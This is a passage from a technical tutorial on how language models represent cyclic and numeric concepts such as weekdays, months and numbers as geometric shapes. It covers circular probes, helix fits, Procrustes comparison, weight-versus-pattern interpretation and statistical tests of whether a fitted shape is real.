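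For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the value Engels and colleagues used, four simple cases work out as follows.

| Distribution | Separability index | Mixture index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly on a circle | High | 22% | Irreducible |
| Gaussian cloud | 0 | 8% | Two independent features |
| Seven one-hot categories | Above 0 | 86% | Features that never occur together |
| Latitude and longitude | Near 0 | Low | Two roughly independent features |

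For points on a circle, knowing one coordinate gives the size of the other, however the axes are rotated. A Gaussian cloud, the round or oval blob of a normal distribution, always has perpendicular axes along which its coordinates are independent, so a round blob on a plot is not evidence of a two-dimensional feature. One-hot categories each have their own axis. With seven dog breeds, for example, six lie at exactly zero on the axis of the seventh.

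Under a strict reading of the definition, any finite set of points would be a mixture, even a perfect ring of weekdays, because a line through two of the days misses the other five. The index works better here, since no band of the permitted width holds more than two of the seven days (29%), far below the 86% for separate categories.

Engels and colleagues treat latitude and longitude as independent, which is only roughly true of real places. Most places near 100° W are in North America, and so north of the equator, while many near 60° W are in South America. On a globe, the same places form an irreducible feature, because the squares of a point's three coordinates sum to 1. Geography can therefore count as one feature or two, depending partly on the geometric model. Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe their sky sphere as the first irreducible feature found in a language model to be both curved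 and more than one-dimensional.

In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues averaged the indices over several pairs of principal components and ranked all 1,000 groups by the separability index times one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under another reasonable way of combining the indices, months fell to 105th. The indices are useful for narrowing a search, but many groups with no known meaning score as well as the calendar groups. The indices describe only the statistics of activations. Engels and colleagues used separate intervention experiments to test whether the models use the rings.

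### From concept distance to path length

Modell and colleagues offer a theory of what distances on such a curve mean. It rests on three premises.

1. A concept is a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two. For dates, the distance is the number of days by the shorter way around the year. For a hierarchy, it can be the distance through the branches of a tree.
2. The representation is continuous and one-to-one. A small change in the value moves the point only slightly, and no two values share a point. Each point is a unit vector, because the theory treats the strength of the feature separately.
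3. For nearby values, cosine similarity falls as distance grows, by the same rule everywhere. If $d$ is the distance between two values, the cosine similarity of their points is $g(d^2)$, where $g$ is a smooth function with a negative slope at zero.

For the closed and bounded concepts the theory covers, a continuous, one-to-one map preserves topology. An interval becomes an open curve that never crosses itself, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points. Such a map could still stretch lengths in one place and shrink them in another, but the premise about cosine similarity rules this out.

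The argument is short. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and $g(0) = 1$ because a vector has cosine similarity 1 with itself. For a small step $d$,

$$\|\phi(z) - \phi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

A small step in the concept thus covers $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times its own length in activation space, wherever it starts. Adding up the steps along a path gives

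$$L(\text{path on the manifold}) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\text{path in the concept}).$$

On a ring of dates with radius 1, the factor is $2\pi/365$ per day. The 90 days from 1 January to 1 April have a path length of 1.55, and the 181 days to 1 July have a path length of 3.12, about twice as much. The straight-line distances are 1.40 and 2.00, so they understate the longer interval relative to the shorter one. This is consistent with the theory, which does not constrain the cosine similarity of distant values.

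To test the theory, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points along the links. Route length correlated at 0.97 with calendar distance for dates in vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model. For colours, route length agreed less closely with distance on the colour wheel.

The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were in nearly perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but lengths along it were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were spaced farther apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced the year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation between lengths rose to 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The plain and logarithmic scales have the same topology, so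 the order of the years cannot distinguish them.

### The premise most likely to fail

As the years show, the premise about cosine similarity is the most fragile, because it requires a single rule to hold along the whole curve. A researcher who can choose the scale after seeing the data can always make the conclusion hold, because every smooth curve has some scale on which equal steps cover equal lengths. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed, so the 0.99 for years is weaker confirmation than the 0.97 for dates.

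The premise can also hold at one layer and fail at another. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compared distances between time horizons, from short to long, with distances along a fitted curve in seven models. Pythia-12B was the only model in which the correlation between the two fell steadily with depth under both prompt conditions. Such comparisons depend on how one measures length. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) divides the stretch between two class means into 150 small steps and adds up their lengths. One can also use a nearest-neighbour graph, but Modell and colleagues warn that a single false link can create a shortcut and cause enormous errors.

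The theory may also hold for a different metric from the one the researcher tests. Modell and colleagues generally had to project the activations onto a few components before lengths matched a simple distance, and the discarded components often had clear structure of their own. The model probably relates two dates or colours in richer ways than by the number of days or the angle on a colour wheel between them.

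### Tangent spaces

The models above describe a whole curve or surface. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) instead examines one activation and its immediate surroundings. The tangent space at a point contains the directions along the manifold, and the normal space contains the directions perpendicular to them.

For a linear feature with direction $c$ and strength $a$, the activation is $ac$. As the strength changes, the activation moves along $c$, so the whole vector lies in the tangent space. On a circle centered at the origin, the vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ is perpendicular to the direction of movement, $(-\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$, so it lies entirely in the normal space. If an activation is a sum of linear features and rings in nearly perpendicular subspaces, we can separate the linear part from the rings without knowing the features in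 advance. Projecting the activation onto its tangent space keeps the linear part, and projecting it onto the normal space keeps the rings.

Mackey and colleagues first tried this on a small network with 16-dimensional activations. They had trained it to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a separate list of eight numbers, and it did the addition with two rings. Keeping only the tangent part of the activation preserved reproduction and reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the normal part preserved addition and badly damaged reproduction. They estimated the tangent space by taking the directions between neighbouring input tokens and carrying them forward with the derivatives of the layers. This worked better than running PCA on neighbouring activations.

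The results for language models were mixed. Mackey and colleagues used a linear approximation of the remaining layers to read likely tokens from each part. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part did at least as well as the full activation on all six test sets. On intermediate steps in arithmetic, the normal part did better than the full activation in OLMo 2 7B, but in Llama 3.2 3B each part did worse than the full activation. This is consistent with some models using curved representations for arithmetic, though it does not identify the curves.

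Mackey and colleagues call the method a heuristic because curves other than circles can have a component in the tangent space. The cones that Engels and colleagues found are harder for it to handle. If the strength of a calendar ring varies from token to token, the manifold also extends towards and away from the origin. If the tip of the cone is at the origin, the whole activation lies in the tangent space, so the method counts a curved calendar as linear. An offset shared by all activations causes the opposite error, because it falls mostly in the normal part even though it isn't curved.

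## The regression that links subspace and model

Once a researcher has chosen a subspace and a shape, each month has scores on the principal components and coordinates on the geometric model. A regression links the two by predicting either the model's coordinates from the activations or the activations from the model's coordinates, depending on which question the researcher wants to answer.

### The circular probe

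A circular probe predicts the cosine and sine of the month's angle, which keeps December next to January. Let $Z$ be the matrix of centred scores, with one row per activation and $k$ columns, and let $Y$ have the rows $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$. The ridge solution is

$$\hat{B} = (Z^\top Z + \alpha I)^{-1} Z^\top Y,$$

a $k \times 2$ matrix with one column for the cosine and one for the sine. Scores on different principal components are uncorrelated across the activations that went into the PCA. For those activations $Z^\top Z$ is diagonal, and the solution splits into a separate formula for each component:

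$$\hat{b}_j = \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}\, y_i}{s_j + \alpha},$$

where $y_i$ is the pair of targets for activation $i$ and $s_j$ is the sum of squared scores on component $j$.

Multiplying back through the principal components turns these coefficients into directions in activation space. If the columns of $U_k$ are the components, then $W = U_k\hat{B}$ has two columns, $w_{\cos}$ and $w_{\sin}$, each as long as an activation. For balanced data, in which every month is equally common, the prediction for a new activation $x$ is

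$$\hat{c} = w_{\cos}\cdot(x-\mu), \qquad \hat{s} = w_{\sin}\cdot(x-\mu),$$

and the angle and radius are

$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\hat{s}, \hat{c}), \qquad \hat{r} = \sqrt{\hat{c}^2 + \hat{s}^2}.$$

The function atan2 gives the arctangent of $\hat{s}/\hat{c}$, using the signs of $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{c}$ to determine the quadrant. The finished probe works directly on activations, but its output depends only on the first $k$ components because both of its directions are combinations of them.

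Engels and colleagues fitted their five-component probe with no penalty and no intercept. Leaving out the intercept does no harm when the scores are centred and every month is equally common. If some months are more common, the average target is no longer the centre of the circle, and each regression needs an intercept. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, included one in their sine and cosine probes for sums.

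### An example with twelve months

Suppose the class means of the months form an exact ellipse in the first two components. Month $m$ has the angle $\theta = 30m$ degrees and the scores $(6\cos\theta,\ 4\sin\theta)$. Here are five of the twelve rows.

| Month | Angle | Scores on PC1 and PC2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90° | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
| April | 120° | (−3, 3.46) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
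| June | 180° | (−6, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| September | 270° | (0, −4) | (0, −1) |
| December | 360° | (6, 0) | (1, 0) |

Over twelve evenly spaced months, the squared cosines sum to 6, and so do the squared sines. The sums of squared scores are therefore $36 \times 6 = 216$ for PC1 and $16 \times 6 = 96$ for PC2. The products of scores and targets sum to 36 for PC1 with the cosine, 24 for PC2 with the sine, and zero for the other two pairs. Without a penalty, the coefficients are $36/216 = 1/6$ and $24/96 = 1/4$. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two components, the probe's directions are $w_{\cos} = v_1/6$ and $w_{\sin} = v_2/4$.

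If the word "April" in a new sentence has scores of $(-1.8, 2.8)$, the probe predicts $(-0.3, 0.7)$, which has an angle of 113.2° and a radius of 0.76. April belongs at 120° and each month spans 30°, so the prediction is about a week early. The predicted point also lies inside the unit circle, as predictions from noisy activations tend to. The angle measured directly on the plot of the two components would be 122.7°. The two angles differ because the plot shows an ellipse and the probe corrects for it.

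A ridge penalty of $\alpha = 24$ shrinks the first coefficient by 10%, to 0.15, and the second by 20%, to 0.20. The prediction moves to $(-0.27, 0.56)$, with an angle of 115.7° and a radius of 0.62. The penalty changes the angle as well as the radius because it shrinks the two axes by different amounts.

### Decoding and encoding

The circular probe is an example of decoding, which predicts the model's coordinates from activations. Encoding predicts activations from the model's coordinates:

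$$x \approx \mu + C\,\phi(\theta),$$

where $\phi(\theta)$ is the point on the shape and $C$ is a matrix of fitted coefficients. In the example with the months, the encoding coefficients are 6 and 4. They give scores for any angle, including ones outside the data. For example, the point halfway between April and May, at 135°, has scores of $(-4.24, 2.83)$.

$R^2$ also means different things in the two directions: in decoding, it is the share of the target's variance that the activations can predict, and in encoding, it is the share of the activations' variance that the target explains. Activations hold far more information than the month, so a probe could recover every month perfectly even if the month explained only 2% of the activations' variance.

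The two regressions also overfit for different reasons. A decoding regression overfits when it uses too many components. An encoding regression fits each activation coordinate separately, with one coefficient per function in the shape, so its flexibility depends on the complexity of the shape and not on the size of the language model.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used encoding to describe how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent whole numbers. To choose the shape, they ran GPT-J on the numbers up to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods, to the activations after the first layer. The strongest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 repeats with the last digit, and one of period 2 separates odd from even numbers.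 They added a period of 100 because it was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The evidence for period 2 was fragile at this stage, because its peak vanished when they used 361 numbers instead of 360.

The first principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99 and jumped at 100, so they limited the fit to numbers below 100. Their model of the activation for a number $a$ is

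$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top,$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

These nine functions describe four circles that share one straight axis, a shape Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. Only eight of the functions contribute to the regression, because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number.

They fitted it to activations at the first number in prompts such as "23+45=", in three steps.

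1. Use PCA to reduce the activations at one layer to 100 scores.
2. Regress all 100 scores on the nine functions, which gives a $100 \times 9$ matrix.
3. Multiply this matrix by the principal components to get $C$, which has one row for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

The PCA probably makes little difference to this fit. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at the first number cannot depend on the second. Each layer therefore has only 100 distinct activations at that position. They span at most 99 dimensions after centring, so 100 components capture them fully. In the decoding direction, 100 components would be far too many, because a regression could match almost any targets for the 100 numbers.

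Kantamneni and Tegmark found a number's position on the helix by multiplying its activation by the pseudoinverse of $C$, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. The columns of $C$ were mostly perpendicular to each other, so the circles occupy nearly separate planes. The main exception was the pair of columns for the straight axis and the sine with period 100. These two functions have a correlation of −0.78 from 0 to 99, so the regression cannot clearly separate their contributions to the overall trend.

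They tested the fit by patching. They gave the model a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix point for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J on each of six tasks. The circle model is the helix without its straight axis, and the polynomial has nine terms.

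| Task | Helix | Nine PCs | Circles | Polynomial | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $b$ | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Divide by 5, rounding down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| Odd or even | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

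For addition, the helix restores more of the right answer than nine principal components do, even though those components keep as much variance as possible. The circles alone reach 6.83, so the straight axis adds little. The principal components do better on multiplication, division and the equation, so the activations contain something useful for those tasks that the helix's nine functions don't capture.

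Two controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation for the result on addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and it still outperformed the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect. They also fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3 and then projected the others onto it. The number 93 landed between 89 and 95, as it should on a continuous curve.

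They also found that a straight line is too imprecise for addition, even when it fits very well. A line fitted to 50 principal components of GPT-J's number activations had an $R^2$ of 0.997. But when they added numbers by adding positions along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an $R^2$ of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of 1.6, which is enough to give the wrong whole number.

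Feucht and colleagues found similar periods by decoding. They trained a pair of sine and cosine probes for every whole-number period up to 150, using Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of addition prompts. The probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The model reuses these features for calendar questions.

Other shapes may fit better elsewhere in the prompt. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined the same three models at the final "=" sign, where the answer forms. They fitted several shapes in the encoding direction for quantities such as the operands, digits and carries of addition and multiplication. The candidates included a circle, a helix with one period, a torus (a product of two circles) and a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value. A ribbon can reproduce a helix exactly, so its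 best fit is never worse than the helix's. They therefore compared the shapes by marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all possible coefficients, which penalises unused flexibility.

The ribbon scored highest in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons and the torus in 230. One or the other scored highest in each of the 338 most strongly supported comparisons. These results show that even when one shape fits well, another may fit better. They do not refute the four-period helix, which was not a candidate and which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted mainly at the number itself.

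### What an affine fit can change

A linear regression with an intercept is an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. It can shift, rotate, reflect, stretch, slant and flatten a shape. Within a plane, it cannot bend a straight line into a curve or change the order of points around a ring.

Because the probe can stretch the activations, its predictions can form a circle even when the activations don't. In the months example, the probe turned a 6 by 4 ellipse into a perfect circle. It would do the same to a 6 by 0.06 ellipse if there were no noise, but the large coefficient needed to stretch such a thin axis would also magnify any noise and make the held-out fit worse.

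Flattening gives a circular probe still more freedom, because a probe on five components discards three dimensions and the fit determines which three. An open curve that winds through five dimensions can therefore look nearly closed in the probe's two-dimensional output, just as a helix looks like a circle when viewed along its axis. In the encoding direction, Kumar and colleagues point out that their coefficient matrix "orients, scales, and can flatten the shape", so even a fitted circle can be an ellipse or nearly a line in activation space.

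Seven weekday means have 14 target values, a cosine and a sine for each day. A probe on five components with intercepts has 12 coefficients, almost as many as the targets, so a nearly perfect fit to the means alone is weak evidence without a comparison with chance.

Some researchers make the two fitted directions perpendicular and give them unit length before plotting. This leaves the plane unchanged but alters the coordinates within it. Distances on the plot then equal the distances between the projected activations, so the months again form an ellipse measuring 6 by 4. But the new coordinates no longer predict the cosine and sine. Suppose that in some plane $w_{\cos} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\sin} = (0.5, 1)$. For an activation at $(0.8, 0.2)$, the probe predicts a cosine of 0.8 and a sine of 0.6, which gives an angle of 36.9°. The usual procedure, Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first direction and removes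 its overlap from the second, which becomes $(0, 1)$. The coordinates are now 0.8 and 0.2, and the angle is 14.0°. Starting with the sine direction would give a third angle. It is therefore safer to use the original pair for predicting dates and the perpendicular pair for showing distances.

A stricter way to compare two shapes is a Procrustes fit, which allows only a shift, a rotation or reflection, and one overall change of scale. With $Z$ and $Y$ centred and of equal width, it minimises

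$$\|Y - c\,ZR\|^2,$$

where $R$ is a rotation or reflection and $c$ is a single number. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition $Z^\top Y = P\Sigma Q^\top$, which writes a matrix as a rotation or reflection, a set of stretches and another rotation or reflection. The best $R$ is $PQ^\top$, the best $c$ is the sum of the stretches divided by $\|Z\|^2$, and the fit is

$$R^2 = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\|Z\|^2\,\|Y\|^2}.$$

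For the months, the stretches are 36 and 24, $\|Z\|^2$ is 312 and $\|Y\|^2$ is 12. This gives $c = 0.19$ and a Procrustes $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 1 for the affine fit. For an ellipse measuring 6 by 1, the Procrustes $R^2$ falls to 0.66, while the affine $R^2$ stays at 1. The Procrustes $R^2$ is also the same whichever shape is the target, so it doesn't distinguish decoding from encoding.

Procrustes is the better choice for claims about distances, such as that the months are evenly spaced on a circle or that two models arrange them in the same way. It needs two shapes of equal dimension, so a researcher can either choose a plane first or add zeros to the targets. Adding zeros counts all variation outside the circle's plane as error. An affine fit is enough to test only whether a linear readout can recover the calendar order, because later layers can also rescale the axes.

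### Weights are not patterns

A plot of the probe's plane or a push along $w_{\cos}$ seems to show how activations change with the month. Usually it does not, because the weights of a least-squares probe are

$$w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(x, y),$$

the inverse covariance of the activations times their covariance with the target. The second factor says how each coordinate varies with the month. The inverse covariance then changes the direction to cancel variation that has nothing to do with the month.

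Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with recordings of brain activity, and one of their examples carries over directly to activations. Let the first coordinate be $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ is an unrelated distraction, such as the formality of the text. Let the second be $x_2 = d$. If $s$ has variance 1, $d$ has variance 4 and the two are independent, then

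$$\Sigma_x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x, s) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe computes $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. It gives the two coordinates weights of equal size, although the second contains no signal. When $s$ changes, the activation moves along $(1, 0)$, which Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. This direction is at 45 degrees to the weights. The two meanings of $R^2$ also give different values here, since the decoding $R^2$ is 1 but $s$ explains only one ninth of the total variance.

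An uninformative coordinate can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first coordinate, yet the best classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$. Using the second coordinate to cancel noise raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

For a probe with several outputs $\hat{s} = W^\top x$, they recover the patterns with

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1},$$

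where $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the covariance of the outputs. In the small example this gives $(1, 0)$, as it should. Regressing the activations on the probe's outputs gives the same $A$, so a pattern is the result of an encoding regression. For a single target and ordinary least squares, it is simply proportional to the covariance between each coordinate and the target.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distraction was much stronger than the signal. The recovered patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with only 0.44 for the raw weights of an unpenalised classifier and 0.76 for those of a classifier with a ridge penalty. A very large ridge penalty turns the weights towards the covariance with the target, but it also stops the probe from cancelling noise, so penalising the weights is a poor substitute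 for computing the pattern.

Principal components remove part of the problem because their scores are uncorrelated, so each decoding coefficient is the score's covariance with the target divided by the component's variance. Dividing by the variance still changes the direction. For the months, the encoding coefficients are 6 for PC1 and 4 for PC2, while the decoding coefficients are 1/6 and 1/4, so PC2 has the larger decoding coefficient even though the ring extends farther along PC1.

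The difference matters when researchers write a new value into the activations. Engels and colleagues used the probe's pseudoinverse to convert points on the circle back into activations. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest activation vector that produces the desired prediction, and that vector need not lie along the pattern. In the example with the distraction, using it to raise the probe's output by 1 adds $(0.5, -0.5)$, which also lowers $d$ by 0.5. Adding $(1, 0)$ would change only $s$. The pseudoinverse and the pattern agree when the ring fills the subspace, as in the two-component example with the months.

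Weights can also transfer badly because they depend on the variation surrounding the signal. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe for weekdays at layer 8 and used it to change the day at layer 6. This had almost no effect. The average logit difference between the original and intended answers was 0.03, where a negative number means success. A probe confined to the plane of the weekday features from a sparse autoencoder gave −2.32 at layer 6. Differences in the surrounding variation could explain this, though Engels and colleagues did not test it.

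Like a class mean, a pattern includes everything that changes along with the target, such as the topics people discuss each month. Matched prompts help, but the formula cannot separate concepts that always occur together. A pattern is also not a good probe, because it does not cancel noise.

### Learning the curve and its directions together

All these regressions require the researcher to specify the shape in advance. Modell's *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (May 2026) introduces the Manifold Probe, which learns the shape from the data. Superposition here means that an activation is the sum of a part that depends on the concept and a part that depends on everything else. The probe uses decoding to find the functions that make up the curve and encoding to find their directions.

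In the first step, it looks for a smooth function $f$ of the concept's value $z$ that a linear probe can predict well. It chooses the function and the probe together by minimising

$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz.$$

The first penalty limits the probe's weights, as in ridge regression, and the second limits how sharply the function bends. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise $f = 0$ with zero weights would be a perfect solution. The method then finds the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Modell builds each function from cubic splines, so the problem has an exact solution for fixed penalties.

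The second step regresses the activations on each function to find its direction:

$$\hat{u}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})\,\hat{f}_k(z_i).$$

This is the covariance between the activations and the function, so $\hat{u}_k$ is a pattern in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, while $w$ contains the weights. The fitted curve is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its function, $\hat\phi(z) = \sum_k \hat{f}_k(z)\,\hat{u}_k$. Modell proves that this procedure recovers the true curve given unlimited data if the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Real data can violate that condition. For example, if the songs in a dataset were mostly newer than the books, a curve for release dates would also contain some of the difference between songs and books.

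Modell tested the method on Llama 2 7B, fitting it to half of the data and scoring it on the rest. For release dates, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year itself, so the first dimension of the learned shape is the same straight line that an ordinary probe finds. For places in the United States, a linear probe predicted the best function with a higher held-out $R^2$ than either latitude or longitude.

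He also used the curve to steer the model. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added a large multiple of $\hat\phi(z)$ to the activation at the end of the title, where $z$ was a target year. He then measured the probability the model gave to release years within two years of the target. The intervention worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's true decade, and had no effect from about layer 20 onward. It worked much better for some target years than for others. The model almost always still answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

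The method needs many more examples than activation dimensions, which for large models could mean tens of thousands of examples. This makes it easier to use for years or places than for the days of the week, because seven values allow at most six uncorrelated functions. For smaller datasets, Modell suggests running PCA first, but then the result again depends on how many components the researcher keeps.

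## Testing whether the fitted shape is real

With only seven weekday means to fit, a probe on five components has so much freedom that it will fit almost any labels well. A researcher therefore needs to know how good a fit to expect by chance before drawing conclusions from the result.

### How well a regression fits by chance

Suppose the targets have nothing to do with the activations. If an ordinary least-squares regression uses $p$ principal components and an intercept on $n$ points, the expected in-sample $R^2$ is

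$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}.$$

After centring, the $n$ targets form a vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The regression can reproduce the part of that vector that lies in the $p$ dimensions the components span. If the vector points in a random direction, that part has on average a share $p/(n-1)$ of its squared length. *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination* (JoramSoch, 2025) proves the formula for normally distributed noise. The formula also holds exactly for a fixed set of labels in random order.

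The expected value on five components is 5/6 (about 0.83) for seven weekdays and 5/11 (about 0.45) for twelve months. On two components, the values fall to 0.33 and 0.18.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. According to The Book of Statistical Proofs, an online collection, the chance $R^2$ follows a beta distribution. Under that distribution, half of all random targets for weekdays on five components give an $R^2$ above 0.90, and 5% give one above 0.999. For months, 5% give an $R^2$ above about 0.79.

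A circular probe has two targets, the cosine and the sine. The centred weekday means span six dimensions, and five principal components cover all but one. The average $R^2$ of the two outputs is therefore at least 0.5 for any ordering of the days, and about one random ordering in 25 gives an average above 0.99.

The relevant $n$ is often smaller than the number of sentences. With 100 sentences for each weekday, the formula gives 5/699, or less than 0.01. This is the chance level only if every sentence gets its own random label. If all the sentences for a given weekday share one label, the probe has to fit only seven clusters, and when the clusters are tight the chance level is again close to 0.83.

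A ridge penalty lowers the expected in-sample $R^2$ by a smaller percentage than it shrinks the coefficients. If the penalty keeps a fraction $h$ of the coefficient along a component, that component contributes $h(2-h)$ to the numerator instead of 1. Keeping 90% of every coefficient gives 0.99 per component, so the expected $R^2$ for the weekdays hardly changes. Keeping half gives 0.75 per component and lowers it to 0.63.

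Testing on held-out data changes the result much more, because a fit to random labels doesn't help predict new ones. With a flexible probe, the held-out $R^2$ is often far below zero. For example, leaving out one weekday leaves six points to fit five slopes and an intercept, so the regression fits those six exactly and its prediction for the seventh can be almost anything. Even guessing the average of the six remaining days gives an $R^2$ of −0.36 when the baseline is the mean of all seven, because the average of six points on a ring lies on the opposite side of the center from the missing one.

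### Which examples to hold out

If the held-out sentences are about days that also occur in training, the test shows whether the model represents "Monday" in the same place in new text, but not whether the days form a ring. A probe with enough components can learn seven separate clusters and assign any target to each, so it can pass this test even if the clusters are in no particular order.

Holding out items tests the shape itself. A researcher can fit the circle to eleven months and predict the angle of the twelfth. The probe has no target for the twelfth month, so a correct prediction has to come from that month's position relative to the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this kind of test with numbers ending in 3. Holding out items works poorly for weekdays, because there are only seven, and much better for the 365 days of the year.

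With so many dates, though, a random holdout becomes an easy test again. A probe that has seen 2 March and 4 March only has to place 3 March between them. Holding out all of March is harder because the probe has to bridge a larger gap, just as holding out whole countries is harder than holding out scattered cities.

The held-out items should also not be used to choose the components, the layer or the penalty. In their comparison of arithmetic shapes, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they refitted the coefficients on training data but estimated the subspace, the candidate periods and the noise levels from all the problems. Their held-out error therefore tests only the coefficients.

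### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A permutation test checks whether a fit could be due to chance. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels and refits the probe, then counts how often a shuffled fit is at least as good as the real one. Seven weekdays have 5,040 possible orders, but rotating or reversing a ring doesn't change how well a circular probe fits it. That leaves 360 distinct orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003. Twelve months have almost 20 million distinct orders, so their smallest possible p-value is much lower.

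In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) wrote prompts that redefined the week, for instance by stating that Monday follows Wednesday. They then compared the distances between the days' average activations with distances around a ring for each of the 5,040 possible orders of the days. The order in the prompt fitted best, ahead of the normal week. Because they had scrambled that order at random, this result is hard to attribute to a lucky choice of shape.

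The result of a shuffle depends on which labels the researcher exchanges. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary one random label and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

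They tested this on parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the network's was 4.5. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Word identity seems to have been easier to read from the first layer, which would have helped the probe to memorise.

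A probe can learn a control task of this kind only for words that occur in training. It can do no better than chance on unseen words, so holding out items gives much of the same protection as the control task.

Control scores can still mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted the model reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a score on random labels comes entirely from the probe and not from the representations. For weekdays that assumption is clearly doubtful, because any model that distinguishes the seven words already contains the information a probe needs to assign them arbitrary labels.

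For continuous targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the targets ten times and reported

$$1 - \frac{\text{error of the real probe}}{\text{average error of the shuffled probes}}.$$

This resembles $R^2$, except that the baseline is a trained probe instead of the mean, so a probe flexible enough to fit noise doesn't score higher for doing so.

A full shuffle of the labels is too weak a control when the main worry is a particular confound, because it destroys the confound along with the signal. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether a state from a chain of reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled labels only among states at the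 same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Similarly, a study of months could shuffle the month labels only within each sentence template.

### Random subspaces

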